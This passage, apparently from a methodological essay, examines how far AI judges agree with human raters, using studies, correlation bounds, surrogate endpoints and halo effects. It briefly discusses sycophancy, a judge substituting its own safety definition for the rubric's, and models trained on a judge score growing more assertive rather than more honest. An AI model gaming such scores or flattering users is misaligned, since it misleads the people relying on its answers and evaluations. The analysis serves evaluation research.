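| | Match with a published formula | Kappa 0.77 | Kappa 0.62 to 0.88 |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Sycophancy | Weighted kappa 0.63 | Weighted kappa 0.60 |
| | Acknowledging feelings | Weighted kappa 0.66 | Weighted kappa 0.61 |

Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but can handle any number of raters. The studies use different measures, so comparing attributes within a study is safer than comparing figures from different studies.

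### High accuracy that carries no information

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that AI judges can reliably substitute for people on the first three criteria, but not on brevity. Their agreement percentages are weak support for this. People passed 91 per cent of the explanations for identifying the problem, 78 per cent for clear causes, 90 per cent for usable next steps and 58 per cent for brevity. A judge that passed everything would have matched people at those rates, which equal or exceed the three real judges' average on every criterion. One of the three, Grok-4.1-fast, came close to doing this. It passed every explanation for usable next steps, and so matched people 90 per cent of the time on that criterion.

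Kappa can be calculated from the published match rates and pass rates. It ranges from about −0.02 to 0.16 across the twelve combinations of judge and criterion, and is no lower for brevity than for clear causes. Brevity stands out in the table mainly because people failed more explanations on it, so a judge that passed every explanation would match them less often.

The judges may be better than these kappas suggest, because the study included no clear failures for them to catch on the three criteria other than brevity. The published figures imply that at least half of the raters passed every one of the 24 explanations on those criteria.

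A separate part of the study, with many more explanations, gives some reason to think the scores are informative when quality varies. The researchers gave each explanation to a model that then tried to repair the program. When DeepSeek-V3.2 worked from combinations of three kinds of debugging information, it succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts with explanations from the top-scoring quarter, 34 per cent with those from the bottom quarter, and 50 per cent without an explanation. Some of the gap between quarters probably arises because some bugs are easier both to explain and to fix. The total score also included automatic checks for readability and for references to the code, but Porbeck and colleagues found that the judged criteria other than brevity predicted repairs best.

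### Weak judges and divided raters

A weak judge can cause low agreement, but so can raters who disagree among themselves or items that hardly differ. In the program study, agreement on brevity was low both because the judges were weak and because the raters were divided. The twelve raters were never unanimous about brevity, and they rated it the hardest of the four criteria to apply. Even a judge that always gave the majority's verdict would have matched individual raters only 67 per cent of the time. The real judges matched them 58 per cent of the time, 9 points lower, because they called about 90 per cent of the explanations brief enough.

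In the court study, the judges' alpha with each other on comprehensiveness was 0.41, against 0.09 among the students, yet each judge correlated only weakly with the students' average score. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid. Their claim of reliability holds only for comprehensiveness, and even there an alpha of 0.41 is modest. On conciseness, the judges agreed with each other no better than the students did (0.08 against 0.11). Claude Opus 4.7 scored about half a point below the students on average, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored nearly half a point above them.

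Part of the 0.41 may also come from how missing legal steps were scored. A missing step got a 0 for comprehensiveness, and the judges recorded more missing steps than the students did. When judges agree on a few zeros among many fours and fives, alpha rises, even if they agree on little else.

The students' own low alpha doesn't mean they disagreed wildly. Their scores for comprehensiveness were within one point of each other 87 per cent of the time. But nearly all the scores were 4 or 5, which left little real variation for anyone to agree about, and this limits how well any judge could do. If one student's scores have a reliability of 0.09, a standard formula from test theory gives the reliability of three students' average:

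(3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

A judge that perfectly captured what the students' scores had in common would correlate with their average at about √0.23, or 0.48. Relative to that ceiling, GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is respectable and Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is poor. The calculation is rough because it treats alpha as an ordinary reliability coefficient and uses only three raters. Still, a correlation of 0.33 would be much worse if the students' scores had been consistent.

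Students and judges did agree on the comparison the experiment was designed to make, which was between three prompts given to GPT-5.4. All three students and all three judges ranked the prompt written by a legal expert first, a prompt based on the Court's official guide second, and the minimal prompt last. Agreement on the order of three prompts is weak evidence, but it suggests that a judge can be accurate enough to rank systems even if it is too inaccurate to score single answers.

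The essay study has the worst figures in the table and is the hardest to interpret. Human marks clustered near the top of each scale, averaging 5.6 out of 6 for relevance. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 gave every essay full marks for relevance, so Gaggioli and colleagues could not calculate a correlation for those scores. Of the sixteen correlations they could calculate for individual criteria, only Claude's 0.27 for originality was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in sixteen tests.

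The essay judges' scores were also inconsistent between runs. Each model scored every essay three times, and Gaggioli and colleagues measured how closely the three rankings matched, using a coefficient from 0 to 1. Three unrelated rankings would average about 0.33, and most of the models' coefficients were lower. Scores that change at random between runs can't agree with anyone else's, so the judges caused at least some of the disagreement. The raters' share can't be determined because nobody recorded which rater gave which mark.

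### Attributes that held up

Huang and colleagues avoided most of these problems by giving their experts a deliberately varied sample. They took the same number of items from each of nine AI models and spread them across the judge's range of scores, so the experts saw plenty of good and bad work. The resulting kappas apply to that sample, and average agreement across the whole benchmark could differ. But they are more informative than an 86 per cent match on uniformly good explanations, because the sample tested whether the judge could tell good work from bad.

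The judge's kappa with the experts' majority label was about the same as the average kappa between two experts for structure (0.84 for both) and for matching a published formula (0.77 against 0.76), and slightly lower for scientific validity (0.82 against 0.87). Using the majority label favors the judge slightly, but its kappas with individual experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, which is similar to the experts' agreement with each other.

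The attributes were unusually easy to define. The judge scored validity using a checklist for each problem, with items such as whether the formula's output can go negative or moves in the right direction as an input rises, and it could run the formula to check. For the other two attributes, it was given the correct formula, so the task resembles grading with a reference answer, which many models do well. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to judge validity and structure and GPT-4.1 to judge matches with published formulas, so only the results for validity and structure compare one judge across attributes.

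FIGS is a harder test because both its attributes require interpretation. One judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored them with separate prompts on a scale from 1 to 4. Pulipaka and colleagues defined a procedure for scoring each attribute. For sycophancy, the judge finds the sentence that most favours the user's side and checks whether deleting it would change the recommendation. For acknowledging feelings, it ignores the warm words and checks whether the rest is still addressed to the person who shared the problem.

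On the validation set, the judge's weighted kappa with human labels was 0.75 for sycophancy and 0.70 for acknowledging feelings. On held-out conversations, it fell to 0.63 and 0.66. The held-out figures are the better guide because researchers usually choose a judge and refine its rubric on the validation set, which tends to inflate agreement there. Both held-out figures are still slightly above the agreement between people. The drop was three times as large for sycophancy, so a team could not have accurately predicted the drop for one attribute from the other.

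Having a checked score for each attribute revealed a tradeoff that a sycophancy judge alone would have missed. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its failure rate for sycophancy fell from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent, but its failure rate for acknowledging feelings rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent.

### Safety is several attributes

Researchers often ask a judge for a single verdict of safe or unsafe. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, divided that verdict into six yes-or-no criteria and had six judges apply them to GPT-4o-mini's answers to two sets of requests. In the first set, 300 requests sought advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions about people, such as whom to hire. In the second, 56 requests concerned violence, self-harm, crime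 and similar overt dangers. The table shows how much the judges agreed with each other in English, measured by alpha.

| Criterion | Advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is helpful | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Is safe | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Gives warnings | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Explains its decision | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Is culturally sensitive | 0.19 | 0.03 |

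Agreement on whether an answer is safe was 0.60 for overt harm but slightly below zero for advice. The pattern was similar in five other languages, although the published French and Farsi figures for advice are identical in every column, probably by mistake.

Without human labels, the experiment can't show which judge was right, only that they can't all be right under one definition of safety. Checking one judge's safety ratings is therefore weak evidence about another's. The warfarin question from the first section is an advice request, the category where the judges agreed least.

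GPT-4o-mini mostly refused requests involving overt harm or replied with a standard disclaimer, and a refusal is easy to recognise. The better results for overt harm may therefore show only that the judges agreed refusals are safe, not that they could agree on whether a detailed answer about violence is harmful. For refusals to give advice, the judges agreed 99.8 per cent of the time, but alpha was only 0.40 because there were almost no refusals. The low alpha therefore doesn't mean that the judges struggled to recognise them.

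Much of the disagreement over advice seems to come from judges defining safety differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, explaining that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges were far more permissive. If five judges called every answer safe and a sixth called four in five unsafe, pairs of judges would agree 73 per cent of the time, close to the 74 per cent that Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed. Haiku was also consistent. When the researchers reworded the answers, its safety verdicts had an alpha of 0.65, the highest of the six. Haiku might be the best of these judges for a company whose policy forbids its chatbot to give financial advice, but it would be useless to a company that sells a financial-advice chatbot.

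Some verdicts changed between languages for no good reason, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the Hindi translation of one answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but labelled the English original safe although it lacked the same warning. From a sample of English and Hindi cases, Vishnubhotla and colleagues concluded that this judge detected appropriate content better than omissions. This is a serious weakness when judging safety, because the worst fault in an answer may be something it leaves out.

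Definitions of sycophancy also differ. ELEPHANT, an earlier benchmark, counts emotional validation towards sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues found that cold replies scored 0.025 on ELEPHANT's validation measure, where zero is ideal, but failed the team's own test of acknowledging feelings 56.5 per cent of the time. A judge that is accurate under one definition could therefore be badly wrong under the other.

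Agreement under one definition also doesn't show that a judge will follow a different one. To test this, researchers can keep the answers fixed, change the definition and check whether the verdicts change as they should. In the warfarin case, the refusal should drop from first to third for safety once the rubric counts a withheld warning as harm. A judge that ranks it first both times is using its own definition of safety instead of the rubric's.

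### Can a capable model score anything that is clearly described?

A reasonable argument for trusting a strong model with a new rubric without a new check is that a prompted judge takes its attribute from the rubric, and following written descriptions is a general skill that developers test in many other ways. Similarly, an experienced examiner who receives a new marking scheme doesn't have to prove from scratch that they can mark. On this view, agreement with people on several attributes is evidence of the general skill, and the judge should fail only where the rubric is vague or people also disagree.

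Several results are consistent with this. GPT-5.4-mini scored two different attributes of scientific formulas about as well as experts did, and GLM-5.3-Flash, given a detailed procedure for each attribute, did the same for two attributes of conversations. Judges disagreed most about safety where the criterion amounted to whether a response is safe, which does not specify whether giving the advice at all counts against the response. The essay judges failed most clearly, and they were older models.

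A judge can understand what to look for and still be unable to find it. Correctness is about as clear as an attribute gets, yet the judges that Norman and colleagues tested ranged from poor to very good at working out which of two answers was correct. Similarly, a judge can't notice a missing warning without knowing what the answer should have contained. A marking scheme doesn't supply that knowledge, and a history examiner given a clear scheme for chemistry would still need checking.

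Differences in the models' general ability also explain little of the variation between studies. The court study used some of the strongest models available in spring 2026, yet their judgments correlated weakly with the students'. The science benchmark used a small model with extended reasoning and code execution, and it had some of the best agreement figures. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but the form of the rubric and the evidence available to the judge seem to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

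The successes may also reflect some selection. Researchers who need a judge for their own benchmark have good reason to revise a rubric until the judge agrees with people, and to drop an attribute if it never does. Published figures for such judges show what is achievable after that work, so they are a poor forecast of how well a judge will do with a new rubric.

The argument's biggest difficulty is the word "clearly". If a judge and its human raters disagree, a defender can always say the description wasn't clear enough, so no result could count against the claim. To make the claim testable, developers need a way to tell whether a rubric is clear before they see how the judge does. They can test whether competent people agree when they apply the rubric independently to answers that really differ. This is a better test than reading the rubric over, since "Is the response safe?" looks clear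 to anyone who already has a definition in mind. By the time developers have run this test, they have most of the human ratings they need to check the judge.

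## What a correlation with one attribute implies about another

Checking a judge on every attribute requires human ratings of every attribute, and a developer may have only quality ratings. The correlation between the judge's scores and quality, together with the correlation between quality and honesty, limits what the correlation between the scores and honesty can be. But the limits are usually wide, and they hold only for the set of answers on which someone measured both correlations. So even if the scores track quality and good answers tend to be honest, the developer usually can't conclude that the scores track honesty to some extent.

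### How far two correlations fix a third

Call the judge's scores J, the validated attribute A and the new attribute B. *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives a short proof of the limits. Put all three on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then split J and B into a part that A predicts and a remainder that is uncorrelated with A:

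J = r(JA)·A + √(1 − r(JA)²)·U

B = r(AB)·A + √(1 − r(AB)²)·V

U is whatever moves the judge's scores apart from A, such as an answer's length. V is whatever makes an answer better or worse on B apart from A. Multiplying the two equations and averaging over all the answers gives

r(JB) = r(JA)·r(AB) + √((1 − r(JA)²)(1 − r(AB)²))·r(UV)

The developer doesn't know r(UV), which can be anything from −1 to 1. Those two extremes give the limits on r(JB):

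r(JA)·r(AB) ± √((1 − r(JA)²)(1 − r(AB)²))

Suppose a judge correlates 0.8 with quality, and quality correlates 0.6 with honesty. The judge's correlation with honesty can then be anything from 0 to 0.96. This range is the product of the two correlations, 0.48, plus or minus √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)), which is also 0.48.

| Judge with A | A with B | Product | Lowest possible judge with B | Highest possible |
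|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.27 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

When both known correlations are positive, the third is guaranteed to be positive only if the product exceeds the square root. Squaring both sides and cancelling reduces this condition to r(JA)² + r(AB)² > 1. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, worked out the conditions that guarantee the third correlation reaches a given level above zero. If a judge correlates 0.8 with quality, then quality and honesty must be nearly the same attribute, correlating at about 0.92, to guarantee that the judge correlates even 0.5 with honesty.

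Reversals of sign happen in real data. A column on Good Morning America's website describes one that Langford, Schwertman and Owens found in the New York Yankees' batting records. Triples were positively correlated with base hits, and base hits with home runs, but triples were negatively correlated with home runs, presumably because triples take speed and home runs take strength.

Many people multiply the two correlations to estimate the third. The product is exact if r(UV) is zero, meaning that the judge's score has no remaining linear relationship with B once A is known. *When is correlation transitive* also proves that the product is the average result if the three variables are random apart from the two known correlations. A commenter on the post points out that this makes the product a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing else.

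Developers usually know more about a judge than its correlation with human preference. A judge with more medical knowledge than the lay raters would mark down the polished falsehood about warfarin that those raters liked, which raises r(UV). If an assertive tone raises a judge's scores more than it raises people's, r(UV) probably goes down. Two judges that correlate equally with human preference could therefore differ widely on honesty.

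Calculating r(AB) requires honesty labels, and a developer who has them for the judge's own validation answers can correlate the judge with them directly. The limits are therefore useful only when r(AB) comes from another source, and A may differ slightly between that source and the judge's validation. Suppose the judge correlates 0.8 with crowdworkers' votes, the votes correlate 0.9 with experts' quality ratings, and the experts' ratings correlate 0.6 with honesty. Treating votes and expert ratings as interchangeable gives a lower limit of 0 for the judge's correlation with honesty. Allowing for the difference between them lowers that limit to −0.44. *Understanding the Impact of Convergent Validity on Research Results* (2010) likewise warns that even modest differences between two measures of one construct can matter.

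The answers may differ too, and r(AB) can change a great deal from one set of answers to another.

### Comparing models and comparing answers

Quality and honesty can be positively correlated across models but negatively correlated among answers to a single prompt. In a hypothetical example, three models each write a polished answer and a plain one to the same question.

| Model | Polished answer: quality, honesty | Plain answer: quality, honesty | Average: quality, honesty |
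|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Medium | 6, 4 | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |
| Large | 8, 6 | 6, 8 | 7, 7 |

The three models' average quality and honesty scores correlate perfectly. Within each model the correlation is −1, and across all six answers it is 0.45. A perfect quality judge would therefore rank the models correctly for honesty but choose the less honest answer whenever it compared two from the same model. A study that pooled the answers would report 0.45, which doesn't show how well the judge would do at either task.

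Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured a gap of this kind for a single attribute. Best-of-n selection means generating several answers to a prompt and keeping the one the judge scores highest. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores released with the data. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Keeping the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave 21.0 per cent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a random pick.

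Differences between prompts accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the judge's scores and 81 per cent in the reference scores. Some prompts draw poor answers from every model, and a judge that scores all of those answers low correlates better with the reference scores without getting better at choosing among the answers. Landesberg's figures imply that differences between answers to the same prompt contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation.

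Some of the weakness came from how the judge reported its scores. GPT-5 could give any score up to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two answers to a prompt tied 67 per cent of the time. When Landesberg asked it to compare answers two at a time, the share of the possible improvement rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent on the same pairs. But in smaller tests with four answers per prompt, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

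Five other judges, tested on 500 of the prompts, also had higher correlations overall than within prompts. GPT-5.2, the best of them, had a correlation of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, while Llama 3.3 70B, the worst, had 0.31 and 0.23. Landesberg took the reference scores as given and acknowledges that they are only proxies for true quality, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The arithmetic behind the gap doesn't depend on those percentages, and it applies equally to the correlation between quality and honesty.

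Landesberg accepts that an overall correlation can be suitable for comparing whole models. Using quality scores as evidence of which model is more honest therefore requires r(AB) across models, while using them to choose an answer requires r(AB) within prompts. The correlation across models is hard to estimate well because a study of a dozen models has only a dozen data points, however many answers each model writes.

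### When all the answers are good

Correlations shrink when the things being compared become more alike, which psychologists call restriction of range. If r is the correlation in the full sample, the correlation in a narrower one is

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here u is the standard deviation of A in the narrower sample divided by its standard deviation in the full one. *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods* (Schmidt, Law and colleagues, 1993) uses the same formula in reverse, to estimate the correlation in the full sample from the correlation in the narrower one. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout.

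Suppose a team validates a judge on answers from weak and strong models, with the correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 used above. It then applies the judge to a new model whose answers all resemble the top tenth of that sample for quality. If quality follows a bell curve, u is about 0.41:

| | Validation sample | Top tenth for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with quality | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Quality with honesty | 0.60 | 0.29 |
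| Product | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Possible range for judge with honesty | 0.00 to 0.96 | −0.70 to 0.98 |

The judge hasn't changed, and a given difference in quality still goes with the same average difference in honesty. But quality now varies much less, so there is less difference in quality to infer honesty from.

Landesberg shows the effect in reverse. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each prompt's set raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, and its share of the possible improvement from 21.0 to 67.2 per cent, even though GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four answers apart.

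Reliability figures depend on the spread of answers in the same way. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 decide whether short science answers contained each of ten checklist points. It was wrong 4.72 per cent of the time. In simulations at that error rate, the average KR-20, a standard measure of internal consistency, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed from one another. For the real answers, KR-20 was 0.52 whether calculated from the judge's decisions or the correct ones. Zhu therefore disagrees with Choi and colleagues, who treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge.

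### Selecting and training on the score

In another invented case, accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points across answers, assertiveness has a standard deviation of 3, and the two are unrelated. The judge's score is accuracy plus assertiveness. Honesty is accuracy minus assertiveness, because assertiveness here means expressing more certainty than is justified.

The judge then correlates 0.80 with accuracy, and accuracy correlates 0.80 with honesty, but the judge correlates only 0.28 with honesty. That is the lowest value the first two correlations allow, and it is below the 0.64 obtained by multiplying them. The correlation is this low because the part of the judge's score that is unrelated to accuracy is exactly the part that counts against honesty.

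Selecting existing answers by this score still improves honesty somewhat. If both traits follow a bell curve, answers that score 5 points above average are on average 3.2 points more accurate and 1.8 points more assertive, so they are 1.4 points more honest. But this relationship may not hold for new answers from a model trained on the score. If the model learns to sound 5 points more assertive without becoming more accurate, its score rises by 5 points and its honesty falls by 5.

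| Way of gaining 5 points of score | Accuracy | Assertiveness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select from existing answers | +3.2 | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| Train, and the model becomes more assertive | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| Train, and the model becomes more accurate | +5 | 0 | +5 |

All three correlations in the validation sample were positive, and the first two were high enough to guarantee that the third would be. These correlations describe how scores vary among existing answers. The row of the table that a training run resembles depends on what is easiest for the model to learn, which the validation sample doesn't show. Wen and colleagues' experiment resembled the second row, because human approval rose with training while correctness barely changed.

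### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have faced the same problem. A trial that waits to see whether patients live longer can take many years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as whether tumours shrink. Some had defined a surrogate as anything sufficiently well correlated with the true outcome, but Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition, under which a test for any effect of treatment on the surrogate must also be a valid test for any effect on the true outcome.

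He turned this into two main conditions. Prentice wrote them as rates of death or disease over time, but in simpler notation, with T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and x for the treatment, they are:

P(T | S, x) = P(T | S)

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

The second condition requires the surrogate to predict the outcome, which is roughly what a correlation shows. The first, which is much harder to meet, requires that among patients with the same surrogate result, the outcome doesn't depend on which treatment they had. Tumour shrinkage fails this condition if one drug has lethal side effects, because that drug affects survival independently of the tumour.

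When the first condition fails, a treatment can improve a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. For example, doctors prescribed certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, and the patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate.

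Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol. He allowed that if researchers showed that the rate of advanced breast cancer could stand in for breast cancer deaths in a trial of one screening programme, they might use it for similar programmes. But he was "somewhat pessimistic" overall, and cited a large trial that improved patients' blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease.

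For a judge, the treatment is the change developers make to a model, the surrogate is the quality score, and the true outcome is honesty. Prentice's first condition would require answers with the same score to be equally honest on average, whether they came from the model before or after the change. Training that makes a model more assertive violates this condition, because a score of 7 then reflects more assertiveness and less accuracy than it did before. Wen and colleagues' results also conflict with the condition, because evaluators' approval was weaker evidence of correctness after training than before.

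Developers can test the condition by comparing the honesty of equally scored answers from both versions of a model. If a team finds no difference after one round of training, the reasoning Prentice applied to screening programmes gives it some grounds for relying on the score after a similar round. Reporting a win rate as an honesty result without measuring honesty falls far short of his conditions.

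### Validity generalization in personnel testing

The best precedent for trusting a measure without a new study comes from hiring. From about 1925 into the 1970s, most personnel psychologists believed that a test which predicted job performance at one company might fail at the next, even for an apparently identical job, so they thought each employer had to run its own validation study. In 1977, the psychologists Schmidt and Hunter argued that small samples and other flaws in the studies might explain most of the differences in results for similar jobs and tests. If so, an employer could sometimes rely on existing evidence "without carrying out a validation study of any kind".

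DeGeest and Schmidt (2011), in *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology*, illustrate the argument with 16 studies of a clerical test at different organisations. The correlations with job performance ranged from 0.02 to 0.39, and only half were statistically significant, which looks like a test that works in some offices and not in others. But the samples were as small as 30 people. The standard deviation that chance alone produces in a correlation is about

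(1 − r²) / √(N − 1)

With a true correlation of 0.20 and 150 people per study, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.08, the same as that of the 16 results. DeGeest and Schmidt attribute 98 per cent of the variation to sampling error. After further corrections, the test's estimated validity was 0.32 and hardly varied between organisations.

Much larger collections of studies supported the same conclusion, though less clearly. With improved methods, Schmidt and colleagues attributed an average of 82 per cent of the variation in test validity to such flaws, up from 70 per cent. They argued that flaws they couldn't correct for probably explained the rest. They also cited two earlier studies in which results from a single workplace varied about as much as results from different workplaces usually do. However, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic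 Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that earlier researchers systematically overcorrected for restriction of range, which would make tests look like better predictors than they are.

People who doubt that an AI judge validated for one attribute can be trusted for another may read too much into a few low correlations from small studies, as personnel psychologists did. Gaggioli and colleagues' study used 67 essays. With a sample that size, chance alone gives a correlation near zero a standard deviation of about 0.12, so most of the differences they found between criteria could be noise.

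Schmidt and Hunter, though, generalised across settings, while the type of test, the type of job and the outcome (job performance) stayed the same. The equivalent for an AI judge is using one that many studies have validated for quality to judge quality on new prompts or in a new company. Even this is hard to justify at present, because a judge is a particular model with a particular prompt, and developers tend to replace the model before it has been studied many times.

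A new attribute is more like a new outcome, and personnel psychology has an example of that too. Psychologists designed integrity tests to predict theft, violence and other misconduct at work. In 1993 Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt combined studies that had measured overall job performance and found that the tests also predicted it. Ones and colleagues later showed in a separate meta-analysis that the tests predicted absenteeism.

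General mental ability is a closer parallel to the claim that a capable model can score anything its rubric describes clearly. According to DeGeest and Schmidt, tests of it predict performance in every kind of job, with validities from 0.39 for unskilled work to 0.74 for the most mentally demanding. A model's general ability might likewise carry over to most attributes. But the evidence on mental ability included 425 studies of one test battery, in which researchers measured job performance across a wide range of occupations. For AI judges, there are few separate comparisons by attribute, and their results are mixed.

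## Correlations among a judge's scores for different attributes

Asking a judge to score five attributes of an answer costs little more than asking it to score one, so many developers ask for all five in a single reply. But all five scores may come from one general impression of the answer. Psychologists use the term "halo" for the way a general impression makes a rater's scores on separate attributes correlate more strongly than the attributes themselves do. If a judge's honesty scores are mostly halo, they add little information to its quality scores.

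The idea goes back at least to 1920, when E. L. Thorndike suspected halo in ratings of teachers because their scores for intelligence and voice quality correlated .63, which he thought unreasonably high. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that this argument relies on common sense about how high the correlation ought to be. They argued that to demonstrate halo clearly, researchers need to measure several attributes, each by several methods. Otherwise, the attributes themselves might be alike, which would also explain the correlation.

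### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Their multitrait-multimethod matrix shows all the resulting correlations in one table. In an invented case, people and an AI judge both score a set of answers for quality and honesty:

| | Human quality | Human honesty | Judge quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human honesty | 0.40 | | |
| Judge quality | 0.70 | 0.40 | |
| Judge honesty | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions. The first is convergent validity, and the others concern discriminant validity. Three of them can be checked here:

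| Condition | Quality | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Human and judge scores for the attribute correlate reasonably well | 0.70: met | 0.45: met, modestly |
| They correlate better than human scores for one attribute do with judge scores for the other | 0.70 against 0.60 and 0.40: met | 0.45 against 0.60 and 0.40: not met |
| They correlate better than the judge's scores for the two attributes do with each other | 0.70 against 0.90: not met | 0.45 against 0.90: not met |

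The remaining condition is that the attributes show the same pattern of correlations whichever method measures them. Testing this requires at least three attributes.

The judge's honesty scores correlate more closely with people's quality ratings (0.60) than with their honesty ratings (0.45). The judge's own scores for quality and honesty were also closely correlated (0.90), while people's ratings of the two were only loosely related (0.40). These results make it hard to defend the judge as a fair measure of honesty, though a developer who compared only the two sets of honesty scores might call it one.

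Failing the second condition is more serious than failing the third. Campbell and Fiske considered the second so basic that it hardly needed stating, while most of the psychological tests they reviewed failed the third.

Unreliable ratings can produce a false alarm. Suppose the human quality ratings have a reliability of 0.90 but the honesty ratings only 0.50, because honesty is harder to assess. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the human ratings' reliability corrects for the noise in those ratings:

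judge honesty with human honesty: 0.45 / √0.50 ≈ 0.64

judge honesty with human quality: 0.60 / √0.90 ≈ 0.63

The second condition is now narrowly met, but the third still fails because even the corrected correlations are far below 0.90. Answers that vary a lot in quality but little in honesty can distort the comparison in the same way. Campbell and Fiske considered such uneven variation more hazardous than a narrow range on every attribute.

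Human ratings often look no better than this judge's. In a study by G. D. Mayo that they reprinted, 166 people had both peer ratings and objective measures of intelligence and effort. The peer ratings of intelligence and effort correlated .66, but the objective measures correlated only .10. Rated intelligence correlated .46 with measured intelligence and also .46 with measured effort. Anyone who saw only the correlation with measured intelligence would have thought the intelligence ratings moderately valid.

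Passing all four conditions shows only that a measure differs from the other attributes in the matrix. A judge that can tell honesty from quality may still confuse honesty with caution if caution was not in the matrix.

### Two explanations for one correlation

A correlation of 0.90 between a judge's quality and honesty scores does not by itself establish a halo effect. In the hypothetical comparison below, one judge measures both attributes perfectly, on answers whose actual quality and honesty correlate at 0.90. The other judge scores quality perfectly, but its honesty score is a weighted average of 60 per cent quality and 40 per cent honesty, both on a common scale.

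| | Accurate judge | Judge with halo |
|---|---|---|
| True correlation of quality and honesty | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between the judge's two scores | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Judge's honesty score with true honesty | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The judges' own scores look the same in both cases. Distinguishing them requires some other measurement of the two attributes on the same answers.

Two attributes are more likely to have a high true correlation across averages for whole models than across several answers to one prompt, where a more polished answer can easily be less accurate.

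Some halo may make honesty scores more accurate on average. If a judge can barely assess honesty directly, and good answers in the set tend to be honest, guessing honesty from quality is sensible. The guess fails on answers like the polished falsehood about warfarin, which are the most important ones for an honesty judge to catch.

#### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

Noise complicates matters further, because it lowers correlations and can make two indistinguishable attributes look distinct. A statistic that allows for this is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt (2015) introduced in *A New Criterion for Assessing Discriminant Validity in Variance-Based Structural Equation Modeling*. It requires several items for each attribute, such as a judge's scores on many questions:

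HTMT = r(QH) / √(r(QQ) × r(HH))

In the ratio r(QH) / √(r(QQ) × r(HH)), r(QH) is the average size of the correlations between quality items and honesty items, r(QQ) is the average among quality items, and r(HH) is the average among honesty items. A ratio of 1 means that scores for different attributes correlate as strongly as scores for the same attribute. By convention, researchers treat values above 0.85 as a sign that a measure has failed to distinguish two attributes. Suppose a judge scores many models on many questions. On average, its quality scores on different questions correlate 0.50, its honesty scores correlate 0.40, and its quality scores correlate 0.42 with its honesty scores. The ratio is then 0.42 / √(0.50 × 0.40) ≈ 0.94, which is above the 0.85 threshold.

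The ratio assumes that every item reflects its attribute equally strongly. In *HTMT2*, Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021) consider this unlikely in most studies and propose a version that relaxes the assumption. Neither version solves the main difficulty with AI judges, which is that halo and a true correlation both raise the ratio when one judge supplies all the scores.

### Summaries scored by experts and by GPT-4

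SummEval, the collection of machine-written summaries mentioned in the first section, is well suited to a matrix of this kind because three experts rated every summary for coherence, consistency (whether its facts match the source article), fluency and relevance. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used SummEval's 1,700 summaries by 17 models to demonstrate MetricEval, their framework for testing evaluation methods. They compared the experts' ratings with scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, prompted using a method called G-Eval.

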